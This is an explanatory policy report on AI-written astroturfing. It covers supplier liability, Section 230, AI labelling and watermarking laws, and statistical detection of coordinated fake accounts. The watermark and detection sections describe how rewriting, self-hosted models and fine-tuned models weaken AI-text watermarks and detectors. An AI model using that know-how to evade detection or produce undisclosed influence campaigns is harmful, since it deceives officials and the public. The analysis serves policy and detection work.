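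| Advocacy platform that writes and delivers | The client, the names, the text and the recipients | Letters sent without consent | Organised letters from real supporters |
| Broker that sells fake identities | That the buyer will pose as other people | The sale itself | Almost none |

A general model provider has the weakest evidence, because it can't see whether anyone is waiting to sign Harrow's letters. Some requests are more revealing, such as the Kenyan operator's instruction to make batches of 50 tweets look like spontaneous comments. But a novelist or a researcher might ask for something similar, and a provider that had to tell these requests apart would need to examine a lot of private writing. If it were liable for every forged letter, it would also have a strong reason to refuse all political requests, including the shopkeeper's.

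An advocacy platform is very different from a company that only supplies a writing tool, because the platform attaches a person's name to a letter and delivers it to an official. That is close to sewing a "wool" label into a shirt. The platform needs only to ask whether the named person agreed, and requiring it to ask would burden honest campaigns very little.

A broker who sells invented customers or copied names resembles the punch-board makers, since the product has hardly any other use. A company that sells phone verification codes for opening accounts is harder to classify. It may have a few customers who test apps or want privacy, but those customers are unlikely to need 20,000 codes.

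The FTC's theory covers only commerce. It wouldn't apply if a broker sold Harrow 1,000 invented residents for letters to a town council, because the letters aren't aimed at consumers. State prosecutors can sometimes use other laws, as New York did against the comment vendors. A legislature that wants to cover every supplier of political forgeries would have to create a new legal duty, which would raise a First Amendment problem.

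A Minnesota law shows how difficult that problem is. The state can fine technology companies $500,000 per violation if people use their products to make fake nude pictures of real individuals. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law during the case, partly because of the harm to the people in the pictures, but called the constitutional questions "complex". An appeals court then put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that courts still have to decide whether the company's, the user's or the reader's speech rights are at stake when someone uses AI.

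A state would have a weaker case for fining a company whose tool wrote a forged letter about bottles than one whose tool made a fake nude picture, because the letter does far less harm. But if the letter uses a real person's name, it still has an identifiable victim.

### Does Section 230 protect a company's own AI text?

American platforms have another defence in Section 230, the liability shield that defeated California's rule on removing deepfakes. It covers information from "another information content provider", a term that includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. A forum is therefore usually protected if a user posts a fake review. It is harder to say whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model wrote the review at the user's request.

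The most relevant ruling concerns share-price scams. People who lost money in one said they had clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements in which a well-known market analyst appeared to offer stock tips. They alleged that the scammers had made at least 86 versions of these advertisements with an AI tool from Meta, which owns both platforms. When a Reuters journalist tested the tool by asking for an advertisement about 10% weekly returns, it added a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system".

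In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case, *Bouck v. Meta*. The scammers had supplied the idea, but the added wording was "still the creation of Meta", according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). On the same day Seeborg dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. Section 230 protected Meta there because the scammers had created the false content themselves.

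Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* victims' case in June, because a federal law on securities fraud blocked their state-law claims. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that plaintiffs who get past Section 230 often fail on something else. A company without the immunity has to defend itself, but the plaintiff must still show that it broke some law.

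Higher courts have not settled the question. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) concludes that Section 230 may not cover AI features that transform users' content or generate something new, while a court has upheld the protection for a platform that used AI only to moderate posts. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it does not cover text that ChatGPT creates. Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, disagrees, arguing that the output depends entirely on what the user asks for (GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). That argument is strongest when the user supplies all the facts and the model only tidies the prose, so it is hard to apply to the dog shampoo review, where the model supplied all the facts.

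Companies may also have to spend longer in court before they learn whether Section 230 protects them. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal to apply Section 230 (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). A small provider might settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of a trial.

Liability for astroturfing may depend on which part of a message is unlawful. Seeborg asked whether Meta had contributed materially to what made the advertisements illegal. In a fake review, the illegal part is the invented experience, which the model may have written. A forged letter against the bottle deposit is illegal because of the name at the bottom. If Harrow's vendor took the name from a marketing list, the model contributed only a lawful opinion. The model's provider would then have a good defence even without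 Section 230, but an advocacy platform that added the name itself would not have that defence.

### What suppliers could be required to do

Advocacy platforms should have to keep records of consent, including the text each person saw, when they agreed to it and how to contact them. LCX fabricated such records in the net neutrality campaign, so the platform should also test them before it delivers anything. Suppose it contacts 30 people chosen at random from Harrow's 20,000 letters. If a share *f* of the names are forgeries, the chance of finding at least one is

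1 − (1 − *f*)^30.

The chance of finding at least one forgery among the 30 names is 96% if one name in ten is forged, but only 26% if one in a hundred is. The test can therefore detect widespread forgery but will often miss a handful of false names. These figures also hold only if everyone answers honestly and the contact details belong to the people named. A vendor that supplies email addresses it controls could answer for all 30, so an agency should be able to repeat the test using contact details from another source.

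Limits on volume suit review software better than letter software. Consumer groups asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict prompts clearly meant for generating reviews in bulk, but the agency kept its ban, which was a missed opportunity. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023, which at its prices implies between 11,000 and 42,000 paying subscribers, if it had no other income. Since the feature began, 630 subscribers had generated more than 100 reviews each. A limit of 100 would therefore have affected about 6% of subscribers at most, and few honest people need help writing more than 100 reviews. Someone faking reviews could open more accounts, but a hundred new accounts all praising the same moving company would also look suspicious.

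The same limit on letters would block a union with 20,000 willing members. An advocacy platform that receives a large order should therefore check that the senders have consented instead of refusing the order.

Platforms should also have to record who is paying, including the client behind a consultant. If this had been required, an investigator could have asked CiviClick who paid for the emails against the Los Angeles heating rules. Checking the identity of everyone who uses a chatbot would be excessive, because most users will never send anything to an official. Identity checks would be more reasonable for business customers who order thousands of messages.

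Every supplier could have a duty to act on clear warning signs, which fits the test in Ferguson's dissent. If several people complain that a platform sent emails in their names without permission, the platform should stop the campaign and preserve the records. A company's knowledge is harder to establish when only its software has processed the evidence. Meta argued that it was unaware of the scam advertisements because it relied heavily on automated review. Judge Seeborg rejected this argument and suggested that Meta might have learned of the fraud as soon as a scammer typed the request. Eric Goldman's blog criticises him for treating what a machine "knows" too superficially.

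A sensible rule would hold a company responsible once a complaint or its own monitoring had identified a pattern of astroturfing, whether or not an employee read the alert. If the law counted only what employees knew, a company could avoid liability by removing staff and leaving the monitoring to software. Treating every prompt as knowledge would go too far, because a general model provider would then have to police everything its customers wrote.

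Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already prohibit deceptive influence campaigns in their usage policies, and their threat reports describe accounts they have closed. They can close accounts quickly, without a court having to decide what the First Amendment allows. But the policies are voluntary, and victims may not be able to enforce them. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs argued that Meta had broken its own terms of service by letting the scams through. Judge Seeborg read the terms as barring users from posting scams without obliging Meta to stop them.

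### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release their models for anyone to download and run. Harrow's vendor could run one on its own computer, where no provider could see the prompts or close the account. At 50 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a small model on a good desktop, generating the 5.4 million tokens in Harrow's 20,000 letters would take 30 hours. Strict duties for companies like OpenAI would then mostly inconvenience honest customers, because forgers would move to software that nobody supervises.

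This is a strong objection to any rule that tries to control the text, but it matters much less for rules on delivery. The vendor still needs names, accounts and a way to send the letters, and it usually gets them from other companies, such as data brokers, advocacy platforms and sellers of phone codes. It would be easier for a regulator to watch the seventeen code sellers that the Cambridge researchers identified than to watch every computer that can run a language model, though some of the sellers will be in countries that do not cooperate.

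A determined forger can also submit comments without a platform, as the student who flooded the FCC's website did. Agencies can make that harder by accepting bulk submissions only from registered platforms that keep records of consent and by limiting how many comments anyone else can send from one connection. Harrow's vendor could still spread its 20,000 letters over thousands of connections, but it would have to rent those connections from another supplier.

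## Does it help to label text or accounts as AI?

Legislators have asked AI companies for labels more often than they have made them liable for their customers' campaigns. The laws contain three different duties. Bot disclosure requires whoever runs an automated account to tell people that it is automated. A content label is a visible statement that software generated a text or picture. A machine-readable mark is a hidden signal that the software company puts into the output and that only a detection tool can find. A script that posts one handwritten slogan all day needs the bot disclosure but not the content label, while a person who pastes in a chatbot's comment needs the content label but not the bot disclosure.

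Suppose Harrow Drinks hires a consultant to fight a bottle deposit. The consultant uses a language model to write 5,000 different letters and emails them to 5,000 real residents, who click to send them to the officials in charge. Nobody has forged anything, and the main deception is that the letters do not mention Harrow, their sponsor.

### California's bot law

In July 2019 California became the first state to require some bots to identify themselves, according to Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. The law defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts and actions are all, or nearly all, made without a person. Whoever uses the bot must identify it, and Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) notes that the platforms are exempt.

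California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is narrow. It applies only when someone uses a bot with the intent to mislead people about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message and so influence a purchase, a sale or "a vote in an election". Users are not liable if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot.

These conditions exclude a lot of astroturfing. A town council's vote on a bottle deposit is not an election, so Harrow could run 1,000 undeclared bots that pose as residents and oppose the deposit. Even if the deposit went to a referendum, Harrow could argue that the bots only gave opinions and so deceived nobody about the content of their messages. The AI-driven accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView were not selling anything. The consultant's 5,000 letters fall outside the law because people send them.

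The law has apparently produced no prominent case. It gives individuals no right to sue, though Mondaq suggests that they or regulators could try the state's unfair competition law. They would have to prove an account operator's intent, often before they knew who the operator was. In 2025, the State Assembly passed a bill to amend the law, but a Senate committee stopped it that August, according to the California Legislature's *CA AB410* (2025).

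### A marking law that leaves out text

The California AI Transparency Act became operative on 2 August 2026, seven months later than first planned. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). An earlier version, the California Legislature's *CA SB942*, would have made companies offer a tool for detecting text their systems generated. The final act can cover a company that generates text, but its duties apply only to images, video and audio.

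For those formats, companies must embed a hidden mark that identifies the company, the system and the time, where this is feasible. They must also offer users an optional visible label and give the public a free tool that recognises the company's own output. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports penalties of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A pending bill, SB 1000, would extend the act to smaller AI systems and drop the optional visible label. On 10 August it was awaiting a vote in the Assembly.

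The act requires nothing for the consultant's letters. If the consultant added a generated photograph of a corner shop buried in empty bottles, an official could upload it to the right company's tool and learn which system had made it, and when. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) says that such tools will "in many cases" show who created the content. But the tool has to withhold personal data about the user, so it will usually name a software company instead. The mark in the photograph also contains a unique identifier, which an investigator could perhaps use to ask the company which customer's account had produced the picture, if the company still had the records.

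### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers text. Companies that provide AI systems must design them so that people know when they are interacting with AI, and must put a machine-readable mark in what the systems generate. Deployers, meaning businesses and professionals who use AI, must visibly label certain published texts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. It did not delay the other duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

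The marking duty does not apply to standard editing, such as a chatbot correcting the spelling in a shopkeeper's letter of complaint. But the letter does need a mark if the chatbot rewrites it in a new style and structure, so many honest letters will carry one.

The visible label applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include politics and the environment. A publisher can leave it off if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, set a fairly high standard for this review. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to check at least the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval is not enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI changes the substance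 after the review. Whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish their name and contact details.

That last condition could help against fake news sites like those of the French advertising agency LKM. Such a site has to label its generated articles or have someone check them and take responsibility by name. A dishonest agency could name a shell company, but that name would at least give investigators somewhere to start.

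The condition does not help with the 5,000 letters, because the Commission does not count private correspondence as published. If the officials posted every letter on a consultation website, the consultant could still argue that the letters were meant to persuade them rather than inform the public. If that argument failed, the consultant would probably have to label the letters, because a quick approval like the residents' clicks does not count as human review.

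Even then, Harrow would have no labelling duty. Under the guidelines, a company that hires an advertising agency and lets it decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. A sponsor can therefore avoid the duty by leaving those decisions to its agency.

### China's broader rules

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and, like the EU's rules, cover text. AI services must add hidden labels to their files and, for many kinds of content, visible ones. Users must declare any generated content they post online. Unlike Article 50, the Chinese measures also require platforms to look for hidden labels and warn readers when they find one.

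A service can supply text without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. Unlike a label reading "AI-generated", that record could lead an investigator to Harrow's consultant. It could equally lead the police to an anonymous critic in a country that also requires real names for online accounts.

| Law | What it requires for the 5,000 letters | Who has the duty |
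|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Nothing, because residents send the letters | Nobody |
| California AI Transparency Act | Nothing, because the letters are plain text | Nobody |
| EU marking duty | A hidden mark in each letter | The company providing the AI system |
| EU labelling duty | Nothing, unless the letters count as published to inform the public | The consultant, if they do |
| China's measures | A visible label, unless the consultant asks for text without one | The AI service, and the consultant if it posts the letters online |

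None of these rules requires anyone to tell the officials that Harrow paid.

### How a text watermark works

Plain text cannot carry signed metadata about its origin, as a picture file can, so any mark has to be in the words themselves. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary set of measures for complying with Article 50, therefore asks companies to put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the Commission's web page on it.

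A language model writes one token at a time, and at most points several tokens would work. In one common watermark design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. The division changes from step to step, so readers don't notice the preference. Someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting how many tokens come from the favoured halves.

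Harrow's 200-word letters have about 270 tokens each, just enough for the Code to require a watermark. A human writer who doesn't know the key will choose favoured tokens about half the time, or about 135 per letter. The standard deviation, a measure of how much this number varies by chance, is √(270 × ½ × ½), or about 8.2. A letter with 175 favoured tokens is nearly five standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one human letter in a million would score that high.

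The same watermark is almost useless in a short comment. A ten-word comment like those the Philippine marketing firm Comm&Sense wrote with ChatGPT has about 14 tokens. At the same proportion, 9 of the 14 would be favoured tokens, and about one in five human comments would reach that number by chance.

Rewriting a letter weakens its watermark, because the new words are chosen without the key. If half the tokens in the letter changed, the expected count would fall from 175 to about 155. Roughly 0.9% of human-written letters would score that high, so an agency that treated 155 as proof would wrongly accuse about 44 people in a batch of 5,000 human-written letters. A stricter threshold would avoid those false accusations but miss most of the rewritten letters. This calculation treats each token as an independent choice, but in real text, names and set phrases leave the model little choice of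 tokens.

According to the Code, watermarks in free-form text may be unreliable. It lets companies restrict access to detection to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results may mislead other people. A national ministry could probably get access, but a town clerk might not. An agency may also have to try several companies' detectors, since it will not know which model the consultant used.

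An agency could learn more by testing the letters together. Weak signals across 5,000 letters add up, so a detector might show almost beyond doubt that much of the batch came from one company's model. But the result would be the same if 5,000 residents had each asked one popular chatbot for help.

Downloadable models are a more basic problem for watermarking, because whoever runs one decides whether to keep its watermark. Under the Commission's guidelines, a consultant who builds a writing system for their own use can count as a provider and have to mark its output. In practice, this relies on people who fake letters to label them as AI-generated. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the letter.

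### Do labels change what readers think?

Even a label that everyone can see may not make a message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024 for *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Each participant rated their support for one of four policies on a 100-point scale, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again. The policies concerned geoengineering, imported medicines, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that an expert AI model was the author, told others that a human policy expert was, and told the rest nothing about the author.

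The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and labeling them as AI made no significant difference. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The AI label also did not significantly change how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

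The experiment gives stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. At the lower end of the confidence interval, an AI label would remove about 18% of the message's persuasive effect. Older participants did respond less to messages labelled as AI than to those labelled as human. The study used only one message per policy, on subjects few people had firm opinions about. Its label, "expert AI model", is also flattering, and a plain "AI-generated" label might reduce persuasion more.

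Other studies have found that readers think less of messages they attribute to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought AI had written them, and another in which they preferred vaccine messages from human authorities. In a third, readers marked messages down very little for coming from AI when the messages matched their personality. These results do not necessarily contradict Gallegos and colleagues, who measured opinions before and after reading. People may say they think less of a message and still change their minds because of it.

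A rule that labels only some AI text could also make the rest more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that when fact-checkers' warnings appeared on some false headlines, readers rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than readers who saw no warnings at all did. AI labels may not work the same way, because a warning that a headline is false is much stronger than a notice about who wrote it. But the risk is greater for AI labels in one respect, because honest users would apply them and forgers would not, so the forged letters would look human-written.

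None of these experiments tested how people react to many labelled messages at once. An official might find one labelled letter as convincing as any other letter, but become suspicious if 5,000 letters had the same label.

### The tool or the sponsor

The usual objection to AI labels is that they identify the tool, while the deception is about who paid or who is speaking. This objection holds for Harrow's letters. If every letter were labelled "written with AI", officials still wouldn't know about Harrow, and they might dismiss 5,000 real people who had agreed to send the letters. A forger who typed the letters without AI would need no label. Under the guidelines, the marking duty focuses on how someone created the content, "not on who created the content".

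A label can still warn officials that a letter may have taken little effort, but a more specific notice would do this better. For example, the notice "A consultant for Harrow Drinks drafted this letter, and the sender clicked to send it" reveals the low effort and the sponsor, and it would be just as useful if the consultant had written the letters by hand. A law could instead require the consultant to include these facts in the invitation to residents, which would avoid dictating what residents write.

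Labels and marks are more useful for pictures and sound than for text, because people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened. If Harrow's photograph of the buried shop is generated, the shop may not exist, and an official who learns that the photograph is generated has good reason to give it less weight. But a generated letter from a real shopkeeper may still describe a real shop.

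Bot disclosure is most valuable in conversation, where models are most persuasive. Someone who spends ten minutes arguing with a bot posing as a neighbour has been deceived about the whole exchange. The EU's rule covers bots on social networks if they can interact with people directly, but not generated comments that a marketing firm's staff paste into Facebook themselves. It may also exempt AI systems built solely for research, so researchers who repeated the ChangeMyView experiment in Europe might not have to disclose their bots.

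Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents that deal with people have to disclose that they are artificial and also "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If Harrow used an agent to message residents about the deposit, the agent could not pose as a neighbour and might have to name the company. But the article itself requires only that people know they are interacting with AI, so a court might not enforce the requirement to say whom the agent acts for. An agent could also name the consultant or a front group instead of Harrow. A legislature that wants residents to learn who is paying should require in the law itself that agents name the sponsor.

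## Can platforms still find networks of fake accounts?

A label works only if whoever runs a fake account discloses it, so platforms also have to look for fake accounts. Suppose Harrow's vendor runs 200 sockpuppets that pose as residents and complain about the bottle deposit on a social network. The platform can examine each comment for signs that a language model wrote it, or it can look for accounts that act together. Examining individual comments now reveals very little. Groups of accounts still leave patterns, but so do real people who agree with each other, so a platform that removes every account that fits the pattern may remove more real residents' accounts than sockpuppets.

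### Judging one comment at a time

The finding that readers could identify AI-written posts only 54% of the time comes from a test designed to resemble astroturfing. Dawkins and colleagues collected 11,000 human tweets on eleven divisive subjects, such as abortion and Brexit, and had language models write tweets taking the same positions. They then asked 250 people which tweets were human. The 54% figure is for tweets from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on real tweets. Participants were right 61.2% of the time with the ordinary version.

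Software did much better than people against the ordinary model but no better against the specially trained one. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was 94.5% accurate on tweets from the ordinary model and 49.4% accurate on tweets from the specially trained one, which is no better than guessing. No ready-made detector was more than 61% accurate on text from any of the specially trained models. Even when a detector was trained on examples from the exact model it had to catch, its accuracy fell from 99.9% against the ordinary model to 71.6% against the specially trained one. Platforms will rarely have such examples, because a campaign has no reason to share its model.

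Dawkins and colleagues treat AI detection as one piece of evidence among several and recommend also looking at accounts and networks. A platform checking whether 200 residents exist has to do that even if no model wrote their comments.

### Looking for accounts that act together

Most methods for finding coordinated accounts follow the same few steps, according to a survey by Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024). The accounts do not have to follow or reply to each other to be detected. Harrow's sockpuppets, for example, could be found just by doing the same things.

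Investigators first choose a trace that accounts might share, such as a link, a reposted message or the time of posting. One case study in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) used the order of an account's hashtags over a day. The researchers connected two accounts if both had used the same sequence of five or more hashtags, reasoning that independent users would hardly ever do so.

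Most traces are less distinctive, so the next step is to measure how much two accounts have in common and give more weight to rare items. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, multiply each item by

ln(1 + *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. If 5,000 of 10,000 accounts share a newspaper's front page, the weight is 1.1. If only ten accounts share an obscure blog post against the bottle deposit, it is 6.9. Two accounts that share the blog post therefore look much more alike than two that share the newspaper.

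The investigator then needs a similarity threshold, but a fixed one works badly because busy accounts overlap by chance. Silva and colleagues found that two accounts with ten hashtag uses each would typically have a similarity of about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 500 uses each, it would be above 0.9 even if the accounts were unrelated. An earlier study, *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), also rejected fixed thresholds because they keep only the most coordinated users and hide the many degrees of coordination in an election.

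A better threshold comes from ordinary behaviour. Silva and colleagues simulate what two accounts would share if each stayed as active as it really was but picked its items at random, with popular items coming up more often. They repeat this *B* = 100,000 times and count the number of times, *b*, that the random similarity is at least as high as the real one. The pair's p-value is

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *B*).

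In data from a Cuban government operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would rarely produce such a match for the less active pair (*p* < 0.01), but it usually would for the more active pair (*p* > 0.9).

Even a low p-value proves little about one pair. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, and roughly 500,000 of those would have a p-value below 0.01 by chance. Investigators therefore look for clusters of many accounts that are all linked to one another.

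A cluster gives a platform reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the accounts are fake. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) searched data from 26 known operations and found unusually dense clusters almost everywhere, but some of those clusters were not the operation. If a residents' association emails 300 members a link to its petition, many of them will post it within the hour. They may look more coordinated than Harrow's sockpuppets on a map of shared links. The platform can tell the groups apart by checking information that outsiders can't see, such as whether 200 supposed neighbours all log in from the same few devices.

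### Sockpuppets in forums and government campaigns

Older research suggests that it is much easier to recognise a pair of sockpuppets than a single one. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) used records of 2.9 million users from Disqus, which runs comment sections for websites such as CNN and Breitbart. Nobody had labelled the sockpuppets, so the researchers looked for accounts that had posted from the same internet address, in the same discussion and within 15 minutes of each other, at least three times. They found 3,656 such accounts in 1,623 groups.

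They then tested whether a program could recognise these accounts from their behaviour and writing. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen sockpuppet above a randomly chosen ordinary user. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The program scored 0.90 when it judged pairs of accounts but only 0.68 when it judged accounts individually.

The result for pairs follows partly from the researchers' definition of sockpuppets as accounts that post together. They also counted anyone with two accounts, including some people who were open about it. In about 30% of pairs one account supported the other, which is the behaviour closest to astroturfing, and in 10% one attacked the other. Operators also tended to write in the same style from both accounts, which language models make easier to avoid.

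Schoch and colleagues examined 46 government campaigns, nearly all from an archive that Twitter published, and concentrated on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked two accounts if both posted the same message, or repeatedly reposted the same message, within a minute of each other. This test caught 74% of the accounts in an average campaign. For the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, it caught more than 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users.

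The comparison was demanding because the ordinary users lived in the targeted country, tweeted about as often and, in one version of the test, used the same hashtags. The researchers also tried their method on a German campaign in which people encouraged each other to get vaccinated against Covid-19. Its participants coordinated openly but showed no more of this minute-by-minute matching than random users did. Many astroturfers also worked office hours and took weekends off, while ordinary users were more active in the evening.

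All these figures come from campaigns that somebody had already caught. If Twitter found them by looking for similar patterns, the test would be expected to find them too. Schoch and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including a South Korean campaign whose account names came from secret service agents' laptops. But in the Twitter data, Iannucci and colleagues recovered the known operations best when they used the crudest assumptions about ordinary behaviour, which treated almost any unusual timing as suspicious. This is probably because these accounts were making little effort to hide, and better-hidden ones never entered the archive.

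### How much a better method can find

Newer methods account better for chance, but their results are still uneven. Silva and colleagues tested theirs on nine operations, and its best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. It ranked the accounts of one Venezuelan operation almost perfectly, but it scored about 0.34 for one Iranian operation, which is worse than guessing. These scores exclude about half of the roughly 9,800 accounts in the operations, because those accounts had not posted enough shared items to compare.

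The conclusion can depend on how researchers define ordinary behaviour. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions, and the share of cases in which detection should have been easy ranged from 36% to 84%. They also cite Pantè and colleagues (2025), who added ordinary accounts to an analysis that had seemed to show several governments coordinating their campaigns. With those accounts included, the statistical evidence of coordination disappeared.

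The size of the network matters too. Iannucci and colleagues turn each pair's p-value into a score, −ln(*p*) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts and is about 2 when *p* is 0.05. If a small group of *k* accounts coordinates among *n* accounts, no method can reliably detect the group when its average score is below about

√(2 ln(*n* / *k*) / (*k* − 1)).

This limit is about 0.2 for Harrow's 200 sockpuppets among 10,000 accounts and about 0.8 for a group of 20. The difference is far greater for the fast tests that a platform could realistically run on so many accounts, which need an average score of about 0.36 for the 200 and 5.3 for the 20. A large network can therefore be detectable even if no two of its accounts look especially suspicious, while a small one can be detected by statistics alone only if it behaves very strangely.

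Combining different kinds of trace helps, but less than theory suggests. Seven independent traces of equal strength should reduce these limits by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. But in the real operations, a typical pair of accounts that shared any traces shared only one or two kinds.

### Tests with AI-written campaigns

If language models make wording less useful as a clue, investigators can still examine the style of many messages together. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, May 2026) presents a scoring system based on four signals: a narrow vocabulary, sudden bursts of posting, phrases shared with other sources, and messages with similar meanings. The paper applies it to 353,223 posts and comments about wars and diplomacy from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit forums.

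IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel, had the highest combined score for four of the six events. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, came last for all six. Its messages were very similar in meaning, but it publishes in Russian, so it shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels. The researchers conclude that no single signal is enough.

Their scores cannot show that any of these channels was part of a campaign, because the study had no confirmed campaigns to check the scores against. Genuine crowds can also score highly. Reddit's main news forum, for example, was among the burstiest sources because thousands of people comment at once when news breaks.

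A later experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis's *TeleTwin* (2026), tested detectors on invented campaigns, so the researchers knew which channels were fake. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 real Telegram channels had published between March and August 2025, then added 5, 10 or 20 fictional channels to their copy of the data. A language model wrote the fictional channels' posts. Most were ordinary news commentary, but some repeated a made-up story. None were posted on Telegram. The researchers generated each of 20 versions of the campaign three times and ran five detectors on the results.

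Detectors for identical text, shared links and simultaneous posting each found only the campaigns that left the trace it was designed to detect, and otherwise did little better than guessing. A detector that compared the meaning of messages did far better, ranking the fictional channels almost perfectly in every loud campaign, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When ten channels were fictional, at least eight or nine of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious were fictional.

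The same detector was less useful against quiet campaigns. Its AUC was still 0.87 or 0.94, depending on the campaign, but on average at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious was fictional. The others were real channels that happened to resemble each other even more, so an analyst who trusted the list would have wrongly accused at least nine channels on average.

The mistakes also affected some political groups more than others. When the researchers lowered the threshold enough to catch 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A different detector, based on wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during a crisis. These differences arose because the detectors flagged channels that relay the same news agencies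 or repeat each other, which some political groups do more than others.

The researchers also built an artificial version of Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well as the campaign's. Every detector failed, because the ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones do. Real people who use chatbots are more varied than these simulated channels, but the result is consistent with the Change.org petitions, which grew more alike once users had an AI writing tool. The detector also flagged the simulated channels that picked up the campaign's story. On a real platform, these channels would belong to people the campaign had persuaded, so removing them would punish the campaign's audience.

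### When most of the flagged accounts are real

An accurate detector can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fake accounts but wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. It will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts and 19,800 of the 990,000 real ones. Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flagged accounts, or about 32%, are fake.

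In general, if a detector catches a share *r* of fake accounts and wrongly flags a share *f* of real ones, and a share *b* of all accounts are fake, the share of flags that are right is

*r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

| Fake accounts caught | Real accounts wrongly flagged | Share of accounts that are fake | Real accounts flagged per million | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
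| 95% | 2% | 10% | 18,000 | 84% |
| 95% | 2% | 1% | 19,800 | 32% |
| 95% | 2% | 0.1% | 19,980 | 5% |
| 80% | 1% | 1% | 9,900 | 45% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1% | 990 | 91% |

The fourth row uses roughly the results Schoch and colleagues reported for the Russian campaign in the United States. They compared equal numbers of astroturfers and ordinary users, and in such a sample about 99% of the detector's flags would be right. On a platform where 1% of accounts are fake, most of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

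Published error rates may also be too low. Xiong and colleagues argue that tests of bot detectors often compare bots with randomly chosen users, many of whom hardly post. They recommend including genuine users who post as often as bots do, and testing detectors on later events and different platforms from those in the training data. A campaigner who posts all day about the bottle deposit is much more likely to be mistaken for a bot than someone who posts a holiday photograph twice a year.

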